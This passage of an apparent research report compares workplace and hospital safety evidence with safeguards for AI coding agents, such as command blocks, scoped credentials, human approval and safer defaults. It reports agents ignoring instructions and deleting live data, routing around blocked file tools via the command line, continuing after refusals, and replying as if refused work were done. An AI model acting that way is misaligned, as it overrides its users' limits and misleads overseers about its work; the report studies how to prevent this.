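The broadest test of the prediction comes from workplace safety. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a Campbell systematic review, covers 100 studies of 120 measures, ranging from leaflets and training to new machines and new laws. Most of the studies counted injuries.

The table gives the main results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an injury with and without the measure. A ratio of 1 means no difference. When injuries are rare, a ratio of 0.28 means about 72% fewer injuries with the measure. The 95% confidence interval is in brackets. If it includes 1, chance alone could explain the result.

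| Measure | Follow-up | Controlled before-and-after studies | Randomised trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Teaching to raise awareness | Up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | None |
| Counselling, such as group discussions | 1–3 years | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) |
| Enforcement of safety law | 1–3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |

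Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches. They count elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so their result supports the top three levels of the hierarchy as a group but can't show whether removing a hazard works better than putting a barrier in front of it.

They also conclude that engineering controls work best when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. Their clearest example is needle injuries, which fell by 51% and 80% in two studies of hospitals that introduced safer devices and removed the old ones. Injuries fell by 22% at a Texas hospital that introduced safer syringes but left the older devices within reach.

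The same problem arises with equipment for lifting patients. In a study of mobile lifts, one hospital had no fewer injuries after introducing the lifts, and few of its staff had started using them. A second hospital reported fewer injuries, but it had also begun to charge each unit for its own staff's injuries, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

The best matched comparison in the review comes from logging in West Virginia. Companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had far fewer injuries than the rest of the industry (odds ratio 0.27). A safety programme in the same state, which gave company representatives eight hours of training and included visits to work sites, made no measurable difference (1.00, interval 0.44 to 2.27). Both measures addressed the same hazard, though the companies that bought machines may have differed from the others in other ways.

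### Weaknesses in the evidence

The figure of 0.28 for engineering controls combines only two studies. One tested a safer container for used needles, and the other tested a safer knife for opening boxes. The knife study's result was not statistically significant by itself. The container study's ratio was 0.18 for injuries that involved the container, but 0.85 for all injuries from sharp objects.

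That gap affects the whole comparison between types of measure. Researchers usually judged an engineering control by the one kind of injury it was meant to prevent. They often judged training and campaigns by all injuries at work, most of which the training may never have covered. A course that halved one kind of injury would barely change such a total. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that 44% of the studies counted injuries of every type.

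The randomised evidence is thin. The only trial of engineering controls that counted injuries, again with safer needles, found a 28% reduction that could easily be due to chance. In another trial, surgeons who wore two pairs of gloves had fewer glove perforations, but the trial did not count infections or injuries. Counselling depends entirely on people changing what they do, yet it did better in a randomised trial than the safer needles did.

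The results of several of the other engineering studies have likely alternative explanations. A redesigned production line at a paper mill had less than half the expected injuries, but its earlier accident rate had been about six times that of the comparison department, and such extreme rates tend to fall anyway. When New York's firefighters received new protective uniforms, burns to their legs fell sharply. But burns to the head fell by 40%, even though the uniforms could not have prevented them, so something else probably contributed to the fall in leg burns.

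The evidence that controls work better when they need no decision is weaker than the needle examples suggest. In the controlled studies, such controls had a combined odds ratio of 0.31, but Dyreborg and colleagues give no matching figure for controls that people must choose to use. In studies that tracked injuries at several points before and after a change, the ratio was 0.58 for controls that need no decision and 0.55 for controls that need one. The first estimate is more precise, but it does not show a larger effect.

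The reviewers rated 32% of the 120 evaluations as high quality, 27% as moderate and 42% as low. Their search ended in July 2015, so the review does not cover AI agents.

The most important gap for the hierarchy is in the evidence on its fourth level, administrative controls. Only two of the 120 measures counted as purely administrative, and Dyreborg and colleagues call the evidence on them insufficient. The review therefore shows that changes to equipment did better than teaching and campaigns, but not that they did better than the checklists, double checks or new working procedures that hospitals mostly choose.

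### What hospitals choose after an incident

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, cite Card, Ward and Clarkson's earlier review of root cause analyses, in which 78% of the measures were administrative and only 3.3% removed the hazard. More recent studies found much the same. *Risk Controls Identified in Action Plans Following Serious Incident Investigations* (2024) examined 822 measures from one UK hospital and rated 74% as weak. Nobody proposed any measure for 15% of the causes the investigators had named.

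In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) read 300 investigations from 56 Australian health services and rated 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. The 43% is not comparable with the 78%, because they used a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale that counts a revised policy as medium, whereas a revised policy is an administrative control in the hierarchy of controls. Reviewing or improving a policy was the most common recommendation.

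Better investigation methods may not change what hospitals recommend. A mental health trust in England replaced root cause analysis with an approach that looks for problems in the whole system of care. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it. The later reports involved families more and scored higher for quality, but 89% of the measures they recommended were administrative, compared with 82% before. The sample is small and the later reports all concerned deaths or homicides, so the seven-point difference means little, but the study found no sign of a shift towards stronger measures.

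One reason people mostly suggest administrative measures may be that they don't think of other kinds. In *Use of the Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC) Technique*, Card, Simsekler and colleagues asked 65 people, mostly recruited through healthcare risk management groups, to suggest remedies for two fatal incidents. For the second incident, 24 of them worked through a list of prompts based on the hierarchy of controls. Their share of non-administrative ideas rose from 10% for the first incident to 29% for the second, while the share in the group without prompts fell from 18% to 12%. The prompted group also produced twice as many administrative ideas as it had for the first incident. These increases were partly inevitable, since participants were prompted for each type of measure by name, and the experiment did not test whether any of the ideas would work.

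Another reason is that investigators look for individuals who made mistakes. In the Australian investigations, 47% of the contributing factors concerned people, although nearly all the investigators wrote that they had taken a systems approach. Severe harm can strengthen this tendency. In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) gave people descriptions of incidents with different degrees of harm. When the patient was harmed more, people held the staff more responsible and were more likely to recommend punishment. Expertise in patient safety reduced this bias but did not remove it. If investigators of agent incidents share this bias, they will blame an engineer more for deleting data that had no backup than for the same deletion when somebody restored the data in an hour.

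These studies show which measures organisations choose, but they can't confirm that the choices are poor, because the researchers used the hierarchy, or a scale much like it, to rate measures as weak. Lea found no agreement in the literature on how to judge whether a recommendation is effective.

### The case against the ranking

Liberati and colleagues think the ranking itself may be at fault. They followed clinical teams at four NHS hospitals. The teams had trained in methods from hazardous industries and were looking for dangers before anyone was harmed. Two teams worked on medication safety, one on sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and one on blood clots. The four teams planned 42 measures in total.

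Only one of the 42 measures was a substitution, which replaced three different devices for preventing blood clots with a standard pump. Six were engineering controls, such as prescribing software that held back a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The other 35 were administrative, which makes them weak under the hierarchy. They included a trolley that kept the equipment for treating sepsis in one place, more senior nurses on the ward, less noise during important tasks, and twice-daily briefings.

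One could conclude that even well-trained teams are bad at designing safety measures. Liberati and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it.

First, the hierarchy ranks measures by type, regardless of how well they are designed. "Training" can mean a lecture or a whole team practising an emergency in a realistic simulation. Some successful improvement programmes in healthcare have relied on training, so giving all training the same rank is misleading.

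Second, the ranking doesn't reflect whether a measure fits the hazard. If patients are harmed because staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, training staff may work better than new equipment. Liberati and colleagues want anyone who proposes a measure to explain how it would act on the particular danger. Without that explanation, they see little sense in calling the measure strong or weak in advance.

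Their third reason is that, once chosen, a measure needs support from managers, respected colleagues who will argue for it, and staff who accept it as a proper part of their job. The hierarchy covers none of this. It may also miss slow, indirect benefits, such as a change in how people on a ward work together.

Some critics of the hierarchy prefer an unranked list of safety strategies, from which a team picks what suits its setting. In healthcare, strict standards may suit care that staff can plan in detail, while monitoring and adaptation may suit a ward where conditions keep changing.

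The argument is seriously limited because Liberati and colleagues classified what the teams planned but did not measure whether patients were safer afterwards. The 35 measures may have been good ones that the hierarchy underrates, or they may have achieved nothing.

A study in the Campbell review gives their view better support. A workplace in Norway made eye protection compulsory for its metalworkers and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, a drop of 93%, and stayed low for ten years. Rules about protective equipment rank near the bottom of the hierarchy, but this one did better than most of the engineering controls. However, the study covered a single workplace, and few employers enforce a rule so strictly.

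A high rank can also be misleading. In Card and colleagues' experiment, one participant proposed preventing a suicide by closing the hospital's psychiatric service, which counted as elimination, the strongest type of control. Challinor and colleagues classed a red, amber and green scale for reporting risk as a design control, although it has no effect unless staff use it.

### Where the two views conflict

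Much of the critique is compatible with the Campbell results. Dyreborg and colleagues also found that measures worked better when they addressed a specific hazard with a known cause. They don't recommend giving up training either, but they advise against relying on it alone to reduce injuries.

The disagreement is about whether the type of measure predicts how well it will work. On the Campbell evidence, we should expect an engineering control to prevent more injuries than a course or a campaign, if we know nothing else about it. Liberati and colleagues deny that the type of measure is a useful guide in clinical work. The available studies don't settle this, because most of the measures the hospital teams planned were administrative, the one category on which the Campbell review has almost no evidence.

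The two sides also had different hazards in mind. Needles injure people in the same way in every hospital, and a cover over the point will prevent the injury. Staff treat sepsis late because they do not recognise it in time, and no physical barrier can help them recognise it. The hierarchy may therefore be a good guide to stopping a known harmful act but not to improving a judgement.

Card and colleagues describe some direct evidence on why rules fail. James Bagian, who helped bring industrial risk assessment into healthcare, analysed US hospital inspections and found that hospitals complied with administrative controls much less when inspectors came unannounced. Advance notice made essentially no difference to compliance with engineering changes. The analysis measured whether controls stayed in use, not how much harm they prevented, but a control can't prevent much harm if it lapses when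 nobody is checking.

Deleting a live database is more like the needle than sepsis, because it is a known act that a host can block. Grigorev's clean-up at DataTalks.Club was a harder case, because a barrier can limit how much an agent deletes, but someone still has to judge which items are duplicates.

### Agent safeguards by level

The table places six common safeguards on the hierarchy. It also covers two points suggested by the Campbell review and the agent cases: whether each safeguard still works when the agent ignores its instructions, and what the customer has to do for it to work.

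| Safeguard | Level | If the agent ignores its instructions | What the customer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions to the model | Administrative, with reservations | Fails | Write them, unless the supplier already has |
| Staff training | Administrative | No direct effect | Remember and apply it every time |
| Human approval | Engineering if software holds the command; the decision itself is administrative | Holds, unless the agent can approve its own request | Read and understand each request |
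| Command block | Engineering | Holds for the commands it covers | Switch it on, unless it is the default |
| Scoped credential | Engineering | Holds, unless the agent finds a broader key | Choose narrow permissions once |
| Removal of access | Elimination | Holds, unless another route exists | Find every route, and keep them closed |

These rankings are predictions based on other industries. They compare types of safeguard, so a well-made safeguard of a lower-ranked type can work better than a poorly made one of a higher-ranked type. A supplier's default settings can also remove some of the work in the last column.

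**Written instructions to the model** are the hardest to place in the hierarchy. An instruction that a supplier's software adds to every session resembles the passive controls in the Campbell review, because the customer's staff don't have to remember it or decide to use it, and it stays in place when they leave. But unlike a physical barrier, an instruction doesn't prevent the action it forbids, as Lemkin found with his code freeze.

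An instruction only makes a harmful act less likely, and how much less depends on the situation. The critics' point about fit applies here, since Anthropic's experiments suggest that telling a model what is off limits works much better when the model has misunderstood its task, like Claude Opus 4.7, than when it explains away the evidence, like Mythos 5.

Developers can at least measure how well an instruction works by running the same situation thousands of times with and without it, which no hospital can do with a rule for nurses. An instruction that cut destructive commands from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 100,000 would be a better result than almost anything in the Campbell review. But a product with ten million sessions a year would still produce 100 destructive commands annually. If the agent's only key lacked permission to delete, the host would reject all of them.

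Training staff is an administrative control, and the Campbell evidence suggests that telling engineers to be careful with agents will achieve little by itself. Training may do more alongside an engineering control, for example by teaching engineers to create access keys with narrow permissions. Training the model is closer to redesigning a tool, but the model can still take the harmful action.

**Human approval** combines two levels of the hierarchy. Liberati and colleagues counted the pharmacist's check as an engineering control because the software would not release a prescription without it. Card and colleagues classed a double check by two nurses as administrative. Both checks rely on a person to notice the mistake, but nobody can skip the pharmacist's. Software can guarantee that an agent's command waits for an answer, but it can't guarantee that the person answering understands the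 command, as Grigorev's approval of the deletion showed.

Command blocks work better in the database or at the host than in the agent's own command line, where the agent can bypass them. The Campbell review distinguishes controls by whether a worker has to decide to use them. An agent may also make that decision, so a block it can override, like Prisma's warning, is closer to an instruction than to a barrier.

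**Scoped credentials** also have to fit the hazard, since a key limited to one project still lets an agent delete everything in it. They also depend on customers choosing to use them, much as the safer syringes in Texas depended on staff choosing to use them.

**Removal of access** ranks highest and is the easiest to get wrong without noticing, as the stray key at PocketOS showed. Teams also have to be able to do their daily work without the access, which was the critics' third point. A team that takes away its agent's access to the live database needs another way to make urgent repairs. Otherwise, an engineer in a hurry will probably give the agent a broad key, which another agent may find months later.

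## Trials and before-and-after studies: forcing functions

A forcing function blocks an action until a safety condition is met. The hierarchy of controls ranks forcing functions above training. Liberati and colleagues explain that this is because people make mistakes, and a forcing function gives them fewer chances to make them. How much protection it gives depends on how hard it is to bypass.

| Form | How someone gets past it | Hospital example | Agent example |
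| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full block | Only by changing the system or finding another route | A connector that does not fit the wrong line | A host that rejects a deletion because the key lacks permission |
| Block with an override | By taking an extra step | A refused prescription that a doctor can restore by calling the pharmacy | A sandbox that stops a command, then offers to run it outside the sandbox |
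| Confirmation prompt | By answering yes | A drug warning that a doctor can dismiss | A request for permission before a command runs |

### Hazards that English hospitals removed or restricted

Hospitals pipe oxygen and medical air to patients, and staff sometimes connected patients to the air supply by mistake when they needed oxygen. A national alert told English hospitals to buy devices that could do the same work without an air flowmeter, the fitting that controls airflow. Hospitals then had to discard their air flowmeters, except those attached to specialist equipment, and cap any air outlets they no longer needed.

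Removing the devices goes further than a forcing function because it removes the hazard and leaves no action to check. NHS England thinks the removal order probably caused misconnections to fall from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23.

Injecting undiluted concentrated potassium chloride can stop a patient's heart. NHS England classes the barrier against this mistake as an engineering control, a level that includes restricting access to a hazard, such as by locking a drug in a cupboard. The error is now very rare, but NHS England's consultation gives no figures from before the restrictions, so the low counts can't show how many injections the restrictions prevented.

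NHS England itself cites connectors that fit only the correct line as an example of a strong barrier, but the special syringes for oral medicine still work only if a nurse chooses one. Hospitals can't discard ordinary syringes, as they did the flowmeters, because nurses need them for injections.

### A prescribing block that delayed treatment

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Prescribing software can warn doctors about such combinations, but doctors ignore many of the warnings, especially those that seem unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

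A randomised trial led by Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure, a "nearly hard stop". The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to either the stop or usual practice. Clinicians who triggered the stop could still prescribe both drugs, but only after an extra step, usually a call to the pharmacy.

Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians' 8,826 prescriptions for either drug set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the stop and 13.5% of those in the other group.

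The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two had waited for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None was harmed.

Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of the stop group's 194 alerts, compared with about 26 expected at the other group's success rate. The stop therefore changed about 85 orders, or 21 for every delayed treatment. It is unclear whether this was worth the delays, because the main outcome was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. Clinicians ordered the drug again after the other 83 alerts, and may have been right to in some cases.

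A host that refused every deletion would create a similar problem for an engineer who urgently needed to erase leaked data. Railway's 48-hour delay mostly avoids this because the host accepts the deletion request but allows it to be undone during the delay.

### Blocks on destructive commands

For AI agents, nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which researchers repeat the same situation many times. These tests can show that a block stops an action and what drawbacks the block has. NHS England counted misconnections before and after a block, but these tests don't do the same for deletions at real companies. The expectation that blocks will reduce repeat incidents across an industry is therefore still partly inferred from medicine.

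Many blocks work by matching the text of a command. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users add a "hook", a small program that runs before a command and can block it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a hook that looks for "rm -rf", a common command for deleting a folder and everything in it. The hook runs before the permission rules, so it can stop a command that those rules would allow. But it does not match "rm -fr", which does the same thing, or the same deletion written in another programming language.

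The order of the checks matters too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the software around an agent apply prohibitions before it consults any hook, automatic checker or person, so that no later step can turn a refusal into permission. By the paper's own account, its software does not fully meet the requirement to apply prohibitions first.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Their categories overlap:

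- **Instructions:** In 56 reports the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model when the software shortened a long session.
- **Gaps between tools:** In 77 reports a restriction covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its command line, so the agent could read or delete the same file with an ordinary command.
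- **Text filters:** In 52 reports a filter judged the wording of a command and missed its effect.
- **Sandboxes:** In 41 reports the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes stopped legitimate tests, and repeated offers to run commands outside them pushed users to switch them off.

These counts show which routes a designer has to close, but they are not failure rates. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue by another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the refusals.

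The limits on a scoped credential apply however the agent words a command, because the host checks only what the key is allowed to do. None of these studies tested scoped credentials separately, so the case for them rests on how they work and on incidents such as PocketOS.

### Written instructions compared with enforced limits

Developers often give Claude Code its standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each security rule. Only about 4–16% of the rules had one, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "never run npm publish" because the rule names a specific command. It has no built-in way to enforce a ban on committing secrets, because its controls can't recognise a secret inside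 a file. Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of the files, so the percentage applies only to the rules it found.

Instructions can still make a large difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, with and without a statement of what they were allowed to touch. Without the statement, the share of Claude Code runs with an unauthorised action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model. With two others it rose from 3.9% to 15.8% and 21.1%. These results came from 76 hand-picked scenarios. In a larger and more varied set, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

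The software around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with the permission checks off, but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing. Agents in OpenHands did not complete fewer tasks overall. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. These rates don't show how often agents take unauthorised actions in everyday work, because the scenarios deliberately include something the agent should leave alone. The same is true of *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark in which 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions over 10,000 runs.

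*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. An agent managed a ten-step purchasing project while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each step once, and only when the earlier steps it depended on were complete. The researchers kept the model and the rules the same and changed only how strongly the state of the project constrained the agent.

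The table gives the share of 128 projects that the agent finished without a single mistake.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with step-by-step reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| A direct instruction at each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus software that refused wrong actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

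Enforcement helped the weakest model most and brought the models to nearly the same success rate. Its advantage over direct instructions is less certain for the larger model. With reasoning, the gap between 88% and 95% could be chance. Without reasoning, the advantage depends on whether quoting a step's code while refusing to do the step counts as a mistake. If it doesn't, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

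Enforcement also did harm when the software misjudged the situation. When the researchers had another model reword the user's requests, the software sometimes linked a request to the wrong step, and the success rate with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. In a separate test, where the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether a task was due, software that enforced its own judgement cut the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. After 70 of 86 refused actions, the smaller model's reply read as if it had done the work. An immediate notice of the refusal solved this.

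In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a full block in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They turned part of each company's policy into code that checked every action before it ran. The code looked for a separate record of the customer's confirmation, so an agent could not pass the check by claiming that the customer had agreed. Without the block, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. With it they carried out none, which the design guarantees as long as every action passes through the check.

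Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the block and 68.9% when it refused actions without explanation. They completed 70.9% when the refusal included the rule they had broken, which is not significantly lower than without the block. An AI judge still found a policy violation in 6.5% of conversations with this version of the block, compared with 9.7% without the block. The judge makes mistakes, but some violations were bound to remain because the code covered only the rules that software could check.

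### What restrictions cost agents

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 models on 89 computing tasks, first with full access and then as an ordinary user with restricted internet access and a mostly read-only file system. Every model's success rate fell under the restrictions, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

These losses are comparable to the delayed treatments in the prescribing trial. They are slightly overstated, because some of the automatic tests rejected valid solutions. Seven of the tasks also required something the policy prohibited. The researchers applied several limits at once, so their results don't show how large the losses from a single narrow limit would be. Removing permission to delete live data should cause much smaller losses if the agent's work never requires deleting it.

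Separating test and live systems is another way to limit damage while leaving the agent free to work. Zhong and colleagues tested a version of this for files with YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the original files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the harm in eight. In the other three, YoloFS held the changes for the user to decide on. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

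An independent test was less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YoloFS on 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. The agent was left to reverse the damage itself, and 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when commands ran without any check. Keeping changes separate therefore works best if somebody other than the agent reviews them before they become final.

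YoloFS protects only files on the user's own machine, so it would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. No experiment in this group tested keeping live and test databases separate.

### How often people approve requests

According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if 93% of requests were harmless, so this figure can't show whether users are careless. A better measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse.

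Yan came close to measuring this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The rate was 88% for a call to the airport, 35% for permanently deleting an old timesheet, and 21% for a public post about the user's travels. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

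Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, though "never" would have blocked the action completely. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully random. The result also doesn't support a simple fatigue explanation, because this group saw fewer requests than the people who decided on everything. The experiment took about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to appear.

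In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over a longer period, through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have become used to approving agents' work, or the agents' code may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

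An invented example shows how extra requests could weaken approval even if the reviewer never becomes careless. Suppose an engineer can spend ten minutes a day on an agent's requests and divides the time equally among them. The chance of catching a dangerous request depends on the number of seconds, t, spent on it:

share caught = t / (t + 10)

The agent makes 100 dangerous requests over a long period, however many harmless ones the software adds.

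| Requests a day (invented figures) | Seconds for each | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60 | 86 | 14 |
| 50 | 12 | 55 | 45 |
| 200 | 3 | 23 | 77 |

The software could instead approve most requests automatically and send the engineer only the ten riskiest each day. If it wrongly approved 20 of the 100 dangerous requests, the engineer would see the other 80 and approve about 11 of them. In total, about 31 dangerous requests would go ahead, compared with 77 when the software asks the engineer about every request.

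More time helps only if the request contains the information the reviewer needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a command that clears old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its history. Grigorev's approval at DataTalks.Club failed for a similar reason.

Automatic reviewers that read only the command have the same problem. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 17% of real actions that went too far. When they tested that reviewer on their own 102 tasks with hidden harm, 62.7% ended in harm. They built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. With this system, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm. The reviewing model wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching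 harmless tasks, compared with 61.8% when it had no report.

The reviewers in that experiment were models. A list of what a command will delete would probably help people too, but the experiment did not test whether people would still read it after the hundredth request.

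## Population-wide changes: default configurations

A command block protects a company only after somebody there switches it on, which people tend to do after reading about an incident or having one. A safer default configuration applies until somebody removes it, so it also protects companies where nobody has heard of the Replit or PocketOS incidents. Similarly, the safer needles in the Campbell review worked best where staff did not have to choose them.

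The effect of leaving a setting alone is clearest when the default is unsafe. AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, come with access keys that do not expire automatically. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study of thousands of organisations' cloud settings, found that 97% of Azure organisations leave this default unchanged. Amazon's comparable service, Bedrock, does not create such keys automatically, and 17% of the organisations on it use them. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the Azure figure counts organisations that have the keys, while the Amazon figure counts those that use them.

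### Older installations and users who opt out

A new default usually misses installations that are older than the change, and it does nothing for users who switch it off. The share of installations with the safer setting is:

protected share = n × k + (1 − n) × a

After a default is made safer, the share of installations with the protection depends on how many were created since the change, how many of those keep the safer setting, and how many older installations have had it switched on by their owners. Suppose 90% of new installations keep the setting and 10% of older ones adopt it. The protected share is then 42% when new installations make up 40% of the total, and rises to 74% when they make up 80%.

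Amazon's rented servers have a setting called IMDSv2 that makes it harder to steal a server's access keys. Amazon switched it on in one popular server template, and since March 2024 customers have been able to make it the default for a whole region. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced the setting, compared with 10% of servers more than a year old.

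A supplier that runs the service itself doesn't have to wait for old installations to disappear. Railway's 48-hour deletion delay applied to existing volumes immediately, because every deletion passes through Railway's systems. The hypothetical supplier in the earlier example would need that kind of control for its fix to reach 90% of deployments within a year.

### Defaults with counts before and after

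Several software suppliers changed a default while somebody outside the company was counting the failures it was meant to prevent.

Microsoft blocked macros in Office files from the internet. Macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals use them to infect computers by email. Before 2022, a user could run a macro by clicking one button. Check Point Research's *The death of “please enable macros” and what it means* describes how Microsoft replaced that button with a link to a page about the danger. Computer Weekly reports email attack counts from Proofpoint, an email security company.

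In April 2023, Amazon made new storage buckets, where its cloud customers keep files, private by default. Azure did the same for storage accounts created after November 2023. Datadog measured the share of storage on each cloud that was open to the public.

**MongoDB**, a database program, used to accept connections from anywhere by default, and many owners never set a password. Starting in 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of these databases and left ransom notes. Davi Ottenheimer wrote for MongoDB that year that its most popular installation packages had accepted only local connections since version 2.6, and that the company was building the same limit into the server itself. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* counted open databases in 2015, and Morag's *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (2026) counted them again using Shodan's search engine.

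From August 2023, **GitHub** users could choose to be blocked from publishing code that contains a secret GitHub recognises, such as a password or access key. GitHub made the block the default for public projects in February 2024 (*Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, 2024). In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), GitGuardian counted the secrets that still got through.

| Change of default | Earlier count | Later count | Source |
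| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft: macros from the internet blocked (2022) | Just under 70 email campaigns with the main type of macro (October 2021) | About 21 (June 2022) | Computer Weekly |
| Amazon: new storage private (April 2023) | 1.5% of buckets public (2023) | 1.48% (2024) | Datadog |
| Azure: new storage private (November 2023) | 5% of containers public (2023) | 2.6% (2024) | Datadog |
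| MongoDB: local connections only (in stages, up to 2017) | Nearly 30,000 open databases (2015) | About 3,100 (January 2026) | Shodan; Morag |
| GitHub: recognised secrets blocked (February 2024) | About 19 million new secrets of all kinds (2023) | 23.8 million (2024) | GitGuardian |

The macro campaigns fell by about 70%, but Microsoft had only started to introduce the block that spring and suspended it for part of July, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Much of the fall therefore happened while many users still had the old button. Attackers seem to have reacted to the announcement, but an announcement would not reduce accidents. By 2023, macros hardly appeared in Proofpoint's data, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

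Amazon's change made no visible difference to the share of public buckets, partly because Datadog published its first figure in November 2023, seven months after the change. The change also affected only buckets created outside Amazon's website, such as by a program, because those created through the website had been private by default since 2018. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states that existing buckets would stay as they were.

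Over the same year, the share of Amazon buckets with a block on public access rose from 73% to 79%. If the share of buckets that were public stayed level while the block spread, most of the newly protected buckets would probably have remained private anyway. A supplier that reports only how many customers have a safe setting can therefore make the setting look more effective than it is. Adoption of the block has since slowed, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

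Azure's figures have a better starting point, because Datadog published the first one in the month the default changed. The share of public containers then fell from 5% to 2.6% within a year. Datadog thinks the new default is the likely reason, but it is unlikely to be the only one. If every new container were private and no owner made an old one private, the number of containers would have had to grow 1.9-fold to produce that fall. Unless the number grew that fast, some owners must have made old containers private, or Datadog's mix of customers must have changed.

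The number of open MongoDB databases fell by about 90%, but this took more than ten years, and ransom attacks also warned owners during that time. The 2015 count came after MongoDB had changed the default in some of its packages, and 40% of the open databases were running one very old version. A user had reported the unsafe setting in February 2012, and MongoDB took more than two years to change it.

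Databases can still end up open despite a safe default when developers copy a configuration that overrides it. Morag found 763 ready-made software images that set MongoDB to accept connections from any address. Two of them had more than 15,000 downloads each. Developers run these images as they are, so anyone who connects one to the internet gets an open database because the person who made the image switched off the safe setting. Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the 3,100 open databases.

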